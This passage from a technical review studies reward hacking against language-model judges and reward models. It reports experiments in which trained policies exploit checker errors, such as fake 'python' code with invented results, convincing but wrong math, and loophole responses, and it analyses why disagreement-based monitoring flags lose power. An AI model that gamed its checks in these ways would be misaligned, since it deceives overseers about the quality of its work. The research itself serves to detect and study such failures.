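|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 36% | 4% | 78.9% | 23.9% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 0.6% | 8.2% | 95.0% | 9.3% | 7% |
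| 0.02 | 77.0% | under 0.1% | 23.0% | 95.7% | 8.2% | 4% |
| 0.005 | 3.6% | under 0.1% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 4.1% | 4% |

At τ = 0.1, training reduces the share of wrong answers from 40% to under 9%. But it also multiplies the ratio of stable to unstable errors by exp(0.48/0.1), or about 120, so the stable share of errors rises from 10% to 93%. Recall falls from 45% to 7%.

After training, the flag also marks 9.5% of the correct answers, a larger share than it marks of the wrong ones. Flagged answers are wrong 6.7% of the time and unflagged answers 9.0%, so a flag is now weak evidence that the answer is right. The result is similar for false accepts alone. When the judge accepts a wrong answer on one run, the chance that a second run rejects it falls from 41% before training to 4% after.

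With stronger optimization, quality falls again. Stable errors score slightly higher than correct answers (0.98 against 0.95), and when the penalty is small enough, this difference outweighs the errors' rarity. Below τ = 0.011, stable errors outnumber correct answers. Meanwhile, average acceptance keeps rising and the share of flagged answers keeps falling.

Before training, the judge is right on about 75% of the answers. It is right on about 5% of the answers at τ = 0.005, although its rule for accepting answers has not changed.

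Rad and colleagues summarize a judge by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, training improves the policy when J is positive and damages it when J is negative. Their code-generation experiments with artificial reward noise show the same boundary. In the worked example, J starts at 0.40 and falls as the remaining errors become harder to reject. It reaches zero at the turning point, near τ = 0.1, where the share of correct answers peaks.

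Some of these results depend on the chosen numbers. If the judge accepted stable errors with probability 0.95, the same as for correct answers, strong optimization would leave about 94% of answers correct and quality would never fall. But the flag would become useless, because it would mark 9.5% of right answers and 9.5% of wrong ones. If the judge accepted stable errors with probability 0.90, training would gradually remove them, and the flag would still mark 18% of those that remained.

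The reversal at τ = 0.1 is also fragile, because the example gives every correct answer the same acceptance probability. Suppose instead that the judge always accepts half the correct answers and accepts the other half with probability 0.90. Training then also favours the correct answers that are always accepted, and the flag marks only 4.8% of correct answers instead of 9.5%. A flag would again be weak evidence of an error. Recall would still be 7%, so the predicted loss of recall is more robust than the reversal.

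### Errors planted in the reward

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experimental test of this argument. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker supplied the reward, and they made it accept certain wrong answers. In some runs it accepted them at random, and in others it accepted any answer that contained a particular word, or any answer within 10% of the true value.

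They did not measure flips, but each of their rules determines how often two independent runs of the checker would disagree about a wrong answer the rule covers.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Disagreement between two runs | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 32% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| A random 50% | 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
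| All within 10% of the true value | 0% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| All containing "Certainly" | 0% | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| All containing "python" | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half the wrong answers lowered accuracy by a few points. Accepting a learnable pattern every time lowered it far more, even when the pattern was rare at the start. When the pattern was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the beginning, but when it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result.

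The researchers then made the planted errors less consistent. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model at first followed the same course as in the collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the pattern and training was close to normal. Because the checker always accepted correct answers, an 80% chance of reward was better than trying to solve the sums while the policy was usually wrong, but worse once it could solve them.

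This is good evidence that consistency makes an error easier to exploit, but it comes from a controlled case in which the researchers chose the errors and the task was arithmetic. Although the pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model, a real judge has many overlapping weaknesses.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They find that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can discover an error and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They also note that researchers have measured nearly all error rates on fixed sets of outputs rather than on a policy's outputs during training.

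*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random noise can lead training to a worse end point, although Rad and colleagues' model predicts that it changes only the speed of learning. A drift penalty helps to explain the difference. If random errors halve the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.5, then at τ = 0.2 the optimized policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 12 instead of about 148. More wrong answers remain, but uniform noise does not favor one wrong answer over another, so it does not make them more consistent.

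### When a flag can survive

The argument is weaker if the flag varies something that the reward held fixed. Suppose the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and always sees the policy's answer first. Training then favours answers that win when shown first. Some may win only in that position, and swapping the order would expose them even if the judge preferred them 99% of the time during training.

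That protection disappears if the reward weights both orders equally. The two verdicts can disagree only if one of them is a rejection. If m is the judge's average acceptance rate over the two orders, the probability of at least one rejection is at most 2(1 − m), so at 99% acceptance the verdict can flip on at most 2% of answers. The same limit applies to two prompts or two random seeds weighted equally in the reward, whether or not their verdicts are independent.

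Some evidence suggests that a judge's inconsistency remains informative when it is measured with changes to the response that the reward didn't include. Gupta and Joshi report that *Reward under Attack* trained a policy against a reward model that scored each step of its reasoning. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which exposed a dependence on wording that training had exploited. To work as a flag, the loss of reward would have to separate bad responses from good ones, and the 43% figure doesn't show how well it does that.

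Graded scores can also leave room for disagreement. The average of yes-or-no verdicts determines their variance, but an average score of 8 out of 10 could come from a judge that always gives 8 or from one that alternates between 6 and 10. A policy that maximizes the average gains nothing from steadier scores. The possible spread shrinks as the average approaches 10, though. For scores from 0 to 10 with average μ, the variance cannot exceed μ(10 − μ), so the standard deviation can be as high as 4 at an average of 8 but only about 1 at an average of 9.9.

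Reward models usually have no fixed maximum score, so this bound cannot show whether several of them disagree more or less about a trained policy's outputs.

Mild optimization may barely change the mix of errors. With τ = 1 in the worked example, 69% of answers are correct and recall is 43%, almost the same as before training. Keeping only answers that the judge accepts once has a similarly small effect. About 18% of the remaining errors are stable, and a new pair of runs disagrees on 42% of the errors.

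Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse how much selection is safe. In their mathematical model, a system draws k answers and favours those nearest to the judge's target, which may differ from the truth. Drawing more answers keeps reducing the error if the difference is small, but if it is large, the error falls at first and then rises. Making the selection less strict widens the range of judges for which more answers always help. The judge in this model has no noise, so it would give the same judgement on every repeat, whether selection was reducing the error or increasing it.

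Finally, a policy can exploit a stable error only if it can produce the answers that trigger it. In Rad and colleagues' model, an answer type with zero starting probability never appears. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded an instruction-tuned Qwen model for writing "python", it never wrote the word during training, and its results matched those of a run with a correct checker. Their models also had difficulty exploiting some rules based on the exact length of the answer.

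Rarity alone gives less protection. If stable errors made up only 0.1% of the starting answers in the worked example, they would still reach about 40% at τ = 0.005, assuming that training finds the exact optimum. But Egashira and colleagues' runs produced only about 128,000 answers each, so an error with a probability of one in a million would probably never have appeared for the checker to reward.

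### Fewer errors or a weaker flag

Precision may fall after training partly because errors are rarer. In the worked example, precision falls from 76% before training to 7% at τ = 0.1. If training had reduced the number of errors by the same amount without changing their mix, precision would have been 32%. The drop from 76% to 32% is therefore due to the policy making fewer errors, and the rest is due to the flag no longer distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

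In Rad and colleagues' model, the judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, so two runs are equally likely to disagree on any of them. Training can therefore change how common wrong answers are without changing the flag's recall. Recall falls only if the judge accepts some wrong answers more consistently than others and training favours those, or if the judge itself changes.

Recall could also fall because a more capable policy's errors are harder to recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Nobody had trained those models against the judge. A policy that improves during training could become harder to check in the same way, even if it never exploited a weakness in the judge's scoring.

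## Does disagreement between reward models rise or fall during training?

A consistency flag can compare the scores of several reward models, but only experiments can show whether training makes those scores agree more or less. Experiments so far have found that disagreement rises in one sense, but that errors the models share go undetected.

### What the overoptimization curves measure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment on this kind of training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold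 model's scores for the policy's responses.

The average gold score R, counted from the starting policy's average, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and α and β are fitted constants. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast overoptimization erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

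Gao and his co-authors attribute most of the decline to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when extra length no longer helps.

The curves are weak evidence about flags because every point is an average. A half-point drop could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that one answer in twenty became ten points worse, which would be much easier to flag. The gap between proxy and gold scores did widen, which is a disagreement between the rewarded judge and one outside the reward. But the gold model defined the truth in this experiment, so it was always correct, which no real held-out judge is guaranteed to be. Each run also used only one proxy, so disagreement within a panel could not be measured.

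Later studies extended the curves but still measured averages. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score they could reach grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This growth is slow, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only about 40% over the range they tested. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

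### Twenty-five reward models that agree until optimization

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured disagreement directly. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

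The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that stay true to the article (XSum/NLI). On ordinary responses, the 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate. The largest TL;DR models agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Best-of-n selection revealed the differences. For the largest TL;DR models, the table shows the chosen summary's average score from the reward model that chose it, followed by its average scores from the other reward models.

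| Summaries to choose from | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the choosing model's score and the scores from models with different pretraining grew from 0.15 points when choosing from 2 summaries to 0.53 when choosing from 64. It stayed proportional to the gain in score, since the other models' scores rose by about 76% as much as the choosing model's in both cases. The optimizer's curse predicts this when each model has its own errors and selection adds them up at a steady rate.

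At n = 64, the outside models still gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.35, far above the 0.67 they gave an unselected summary. A flag that fires when an outside model scores an output below an unselected one would therefore rarely have fired, even though the disagreement had more than tripled.

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the TL;DR policy against a single reward model. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation between models fell as training went on, and it fell most when the drift penalty was weak and when the two models had different pretraining. This suggests that disagreement with reward models not used in training the policy grows during training.

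Rank correlation, however, only indirectly measures the disagreement that a flag relies on. It measures how similarly two models order the policy's five summaries, and they can order them differently while both scoring all five highly. It can also fall because the summaries have become more alike. Suppose each model's score has a part that both models share, with variance S across the five summaries, and a part of its own, with variance V. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is S/(S + V). If training makes the summaries more similar and S drops from 3 to 1 while V stays at 1, the correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although neither model has become less reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues did not separate this effect from real disagreement about quality.

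### Errors that the whole ensemble approves

The second finding from the same experiments points the other way. Eisenstein and colleagues grouped five reward models into an ensemble and used their combined score as the reward. The members of a "pretraining ensemble" come from different pretraining runs, while those of a "fine-tuning ensemble" share a pretraining run. In one output from the Helpfulness task, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the ensemble could reduce the effect of that mistake. But in another output, every member of a different ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

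To see how common such shared errors become, the researchers trained policies against a pretraining ensemble and against each member alone, and looked for changes in style.

- In Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After training, roughly half of the outputs were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
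- In TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the post. People had preferred only slightly longer summaries.
- In XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict the article.

Averaging could not stop these changes because the members shared the preference behind them. They all favored lists, even though the human choices showed no sign of that preference. All five members were trained on the same human comparisons and the same kind of web text, so different seeds were unlikely to make them differ on this.

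These figures count answers written as lists, some of which were no doubt good. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble did not resist the drift toward lists, but it doesn't report the number of false accepts or the spread of the members' scores on the list answers, which a panel flag would use.

### Why doubt disappears far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier work on neural networks. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the verdict, but underestimate it on inputs far from their training data. Optimization pushes the policy's outputs away from the boundary, into regions where all the ensemble's members extend the same learned pattern and make the same mistake.

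Suppose five reward models have learned to reward length, some slightly more strongly than others. Each score is a response's margin over a fixed reference response, so the logistic function converts it into the probability that the response beats the reference.

| Reward model | Score for an ordinary response | Probability it wins | Score for a very long response | Probability it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
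| A | −0.4 | 40% | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| B | −0.2 | 45% | 4.3 | 98.7% |
| C | 0.0 | 50% | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| D | 0.2 | 55% | 5.7 | 99.7% |
| E | 0.4 | 60% | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 7.0 points | 0.99 | 0.9 points |

For the ordinary response, two models score the reference higher, two score the response higher, and one scores them about equally. All five give the very long response a probability near 1 of being better than the reference. But their raw scores for it are more than three times as spread out, because small differences in how much each model rewards length add up over a long response.

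So whether disagreement rises or falls can depend on the scale used to measure it. A flag based on votes or probabilities would not mark outputs like the long response. A flag based on raw scores, with a threshold set on ordinary responses, might mark nearly all of them, including the good ones. In both cases the flag would stop separating good outputs from bad.

Raw scores can also exaggerate disagreement. The usual training rule depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to every score for that prompt without changing any preference. Two models can therefore differ by several points while ranking the responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the scores of each training pair towards a sum of zero. Anyone who uses score spread as a flag needs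 a similar correction.

If the boundary explanation is right, a useful warning would measure how unfamiliar an output is as well as how much the models disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on such methods. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes this approach, with a penalty that grows as a response's internal features move away from those typical of the starting policy. The penalty can apply even when every reward model approves the output. But training is supposed to change the policy, so some unfamiliar outputs will be improvements.

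### Does the spread help when it is part of the reward?

Ensembles improved results even though they missed shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model to compare each selected TL;DR summary with one from the starting policy. When the largest reward models selected from 64 summaries, the summaries chosen by pretraining ensembles won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models. Using five models instead of one therefore helped more than twice as much when their pretraining differed.

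They also tested subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from the average. This made almost no difference, though it should have beaten the plain average if the spread picked out bad outputs. The win rate for the pretraining ensemble was 89.5% with the subtraction and 90.0% without it. On Helpfulness, with 32 responses to choose from, it was 79.7% with the subtraction and 81.6% without. The subtraction did slightly better only in some settings, mostly with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

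Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. The next table shows Helpfulness results for the smallest reward models, as scored by the larger T5 model. The drift penalty weakens from the top row to the bottom.

| Drift penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, average | Pretraining ensemble, average | Pretraining ensemble, average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
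| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Quality collapsed with the single model and nearly collapsed with the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble held up much better, but its quality had also fallen from its peak at the weakest penalty. Subtracting the spread lowered its quality further at that penalty, where a warning about bad outputs would have been most valuable. The subtraction helped the fine-tuning ensemble a little at the same penalty, raising its score from 0.04 to 0.24. The experiments used only a weight of one on the spread, and a different weight might have done better. Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels, reached more optimistic conclusions about ensembles.

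The larger T5 evaluator, which had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, missed some of the overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found more when they used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data, as the evaluator.

A recent test also found little benefit from penalizing disagreement between judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five judges to select from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using all five judges gave better selections than using one, but the share of correct selections was 10.8% with the penalty and 10.0% with a plain average, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was limited because the model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems.

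### A weak signal even before training

Using disagreement between reward models in the reward may have little effect because disagreement was never a good guide to error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether it tracks error on ordinary summaries, with no policy trained against the reward. They built ensembles of up to 42 reward models from one pretrained language model, varying the random starting weights of the final layer and the comparisons each model was trained on.

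To get exact answers to compare against, they first trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on a subset of those comparisons, with labels drawn from the oracle. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predicted probabilities with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence from the oracle's probabilities.

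The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. The variance explained an estimated 13% of the variation in error at most. Using it to choose which comparisons people should label next worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, so the weakness was specifically that disagreement between members was a poor guide to error.

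Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles supports this. However, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on a shared foundation and found that they still differed substantially in how strongly they preferred one response to another. Its variance figures don't show whether the disputed responses were the misjudged ones. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and initialization mattered most. It also found that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, so a correlation of 0.36 may not be the highest achievable.

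### How far the T5 results carry over

The T5 reward models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Within the range that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, larger reward models reduced overoptimization but did not agree more often. With a drift penalty of 0.025 on Helpfulness, training against a single model ended at −0.35 for the smallest size and 2.32 for the largest. But when two TL;DR models with different pretraining each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 30% of the time at the smallest size and 26% at the largest. For models with the same pretraining, agreement fell from 59% to 43%. Sharing a pretrained model therefore raised agreement at both sizes, but by less at the largest.

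Pretraining also affects current reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models words about love and friendship. The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. In the underlying language models, the gap between "freedom" and "love" mostly grew with model size. One-word answers differ greatly from full responses, but the study suggests that two model families differ in more ways than the five T5 models, which shared an architecture and a source of text.

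Newer evidence also suggests that ensembles help and that shared errors limit how much. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the benefit with small reward models that use the internal representations of Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the training labels were wrong, which suggests that ensembles work partly by averaging out labelling noise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding more members only brings the policy closer to the one that bias favours.

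Mixing model families did not prevent overoptimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward was the average judgment of four prompted language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the panel's score kept rising. One judge was the policy itself, which may have made the panel easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed throughout training. The average had therefore become a poor guide to accuracy, but this result does not show how often all four judges approved the same wrong answer.

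The one recent study that tracked ensemble spread during training provides weak evidence and is hard to interpret. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy from three different starting points against three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each. Runs with more overoptimization, by the study's measure, also had more spread among the reward models, averaging 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09. If this held generally, spread would still be a warning sign during training. But with only three runs, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The reported gap between reward and accuracy was also negative for most of the training, which by the study's own definition means that reward lagged behind accuracy.

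Best-of-n experiments cannot supply the missing evidence, although they take less compute to run on large models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted its best-of-n results well but its reinforcement learning results poorly. This is partly because training results depend on how well the reward model's base model and training prompts match the policy's.

Eisenstein and colleagues' central measurement was how much reward models with shared and separate pretraining agree at successive stages of reinforcement learning, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it. There is good evidence beyond T5 that ensembles tend to approve errors their members share, but the amounts, such as the rise in lists from 8% to about half, come from one setup. The evidence for the fall in rank correlation comes from a single summarization task. No one in this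 line of work has measured a disagreement flag's recall against gold labels before and after training, so the size of any loss in recall is unknown for reward models.

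## What errors remain after reinforcement learning against a language-model judge?

After a policy is trained against a language-model judge, the judge can accept most of the wrong answers the policy still gives. Several experiments from 2026 found this, and their figures suggest that running the judge a second time would expose few of these errors. Only one of the studies ran the judge repeatedly on a trained policy's outputs.

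### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, against its own judgments. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, and then judged them without a reference answer. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers, making the one the judge had accepted more likely and the one it had rejected less likely. Like GRPO, DPO pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts.

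After two rounds, Zhou checked the policy's answers to 1,319 new questions against an answer key not used in training. The first two rows of the table are averages over three training runs. The last two rows come from the most conservative run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |
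| Wrong answers all three judges on a panel accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, the policy satisfied the judge much more often but was no better at mathematics. The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than those it accepted before training. When training rewarded matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from the training method.

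Accuracy was low partly because Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy equals the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected, so it cannot exceed the policy's error rate. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions on which the policy was already 89% accurate, training did not inflate the judge's pass rate.

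### How many of these errors could a second run expose?

Zhou reports no repeat judgments, but the pass rate limits how often they could disagree. At a pass rate of 94%, the 2m(1 − m) bound derived earlier means two independent runs can disagree on at most 11.3% of outputs. About 80% of the outputs are wrong, so even if every disagreement fell on a wrong answer, disagreement would flag at most about 14% of the wrong answers. For the untrained policy, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 51% of wrong answers.

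The ceiling for false accepts alone is lower. In the training run with the 90.6% figure, if the judge accepts a wrong answer once, the chance that it rejects the answer when it judges it a second time is at most 9.4%. Before training, the limit was 34.9%.

These calculations assume that both runs use the same prompt, that their random choices are independent, and that the measured pass rate reflects the judge's average probability of accepting an answer. The flag reaches the ceiling only if the judge accepts every answer with the same probability. If it always accepts 94% of the answers and always rejects the other 6%, two runs never disagree and the flag catches nothing. Training therefore lowered the repeat flag's maximum possible recall, but its actual recall before and after training is unknown.

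More runs would raise the upper bound on the share of wrong answers the flag could mark. With ten runs and a warning whenever the verdicts are not unanimous, the flag could mark up to 63% of wrong answers after training, compared with 99% before. It could also mark up to 30% of correct answers. When the policy could reason before answering, the judge accepted only 54% of its wrong answers after training, so the bound allows the judge's verdicts to flip often.

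The panel in the table combined Qwen3-4B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The three judges unanimously accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across the three training runs, and 55% in the most conservative run. A flag based on split votes could therefore mark at most 35% of the errors on average and 45% in that run. If the judges had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted only 47% of the wrong answers in that run.

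Zhou also tried rewarding the policy only when all three judges accepted its answer. After this training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, so a split vote could flag at most 27% of them. Larger judges not used in the reward also accepted many of the policy's wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge caught nearly all of these errors when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and could accept only a match. Under this procedure, it accepted 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou had first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, but on a sample of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

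A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-accept rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The 71.9% rate is about ten times as high, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its supposedly independent solution. GPT-4 failed in the same way when it copied the miscount in the example about |x + 5| < 10.

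The result also suggests a better consistency flag, which is to compare the judge's ordinary verdict with one based on its own solution. On the full test set, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and only 1.0% of the trained policy's wrong answers matched the judge's. Since the ordinary procedure accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, the two procedures must conflict on at least 98% of the false accepts. They would conflict on at most about 7% of the correct answers. Having the judge answer first can therefore expose errors that a second identical run would rarely catch.

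When the judge's independent solution was used as the reward, it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers from the policies trained on it. This prevented the inflation but did not make the policies better at mathematics, since their accuracy stayed about the same.

Making the judge commit to a solution first works only if the judge can solve the task. In a test on programming problems, Zhou drew 16 programs per problem and kept one that the judge accepted. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the pass rate was 59 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked, and committing first widened the gap to 64 points. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23. The mathematics version of the method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

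Weaker versions of the remedy are less effective. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that handle images as well as text on wrong answers with persuasive explanations. No policy had been trained against these judges. Telling them to answer the question before judging increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%, and telling them to decide conservatively increased it by 25%.

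Common evaluation software does not use the stronger version. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examined the default judge prompts and documented examples in eight frameworks. All of these prompts and examples show the judge the question and answer together and ask for an overall score. Nine tell it to work through the problem while looking at the answer, the form that failed in Zhou's test.

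### Which errors a policy finds first

If training selects for errors that the judge accepts reliably, the error it accepts most reliably should eventually dominate. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide the closest evidence for this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They studied 14 types of response that make no real attempt at a problem but that some judges mark as correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each type and the share of problems on which the judge accepted a fixed example of it. They called the product of these two numbers the type's exposure, which is proportional to the expected number of times the type is rewarded at each step.

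The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The seven judges, unlike Zhou's, saw the correct answer. The policy came to exploit one of the 14 types in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first type it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the type the policy produced most often came first in only two.

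In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two types, chosen so that the predictions disagreed. In one run, the first type made up 2.2% of the starting policy's responses, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The second made up 0.4%, and the judge accepted it on 90%. At 256 responses per step, the first would earn about 3.4 rewards per step on average and the second about 0.9. The policy exploited the first type from step 50 and the second from step 70, and by the end of training the second had replaced the first.

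The most common type of response changes during training because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. At first the judge rejects most of the group, so any accepted response becomes more likely, and the type that collects rewards fastest becomes the most common. Once that type fills most of the group, the average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that type, and only a type that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

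Six of the 22 runs with exploitation, counting those with planted pairs and four with one type blocked, had a later takeover of this kind. In all six, the judge accepted the error type that took over more often than the one it replaced. But the more accepted type did not always take over. In a second run with the same two planted types, the one with 90% acceptance disappeared from the policy's outputs early in training, and the one with 61% acceptance remained the most common. A policy can therefore settle on an error that the judge accepts only moderately often, because it has stopped producing the one that the judge accepts more often.

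One important limit of the evidence is that Lyu and colleagues planted the response types by adding examples to the policy's earlier training data. These examples made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the runs with pairs. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 types, and the three control runs showed no exploitation.

Second, the acceptance rate here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts a response, not the share of repeated judgments of the same problem. A judge could accept a response on 61% of problems and still give the same verdict each time it saw a given problem. The takeovers show that training favours types of error with higher acceptance rates, whatever makes acceptance vary. It is an inference that the judge would also keep accepting these errors if it judged them repeatedly.

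### What carries over to new questions

The errors a policy learns may depend on the questions it saw in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated training questions from new ones in 814 GRPO runs. They trained two policies, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

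On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The policies had mostly memorized which wrong answers earned a reward on particular questions.

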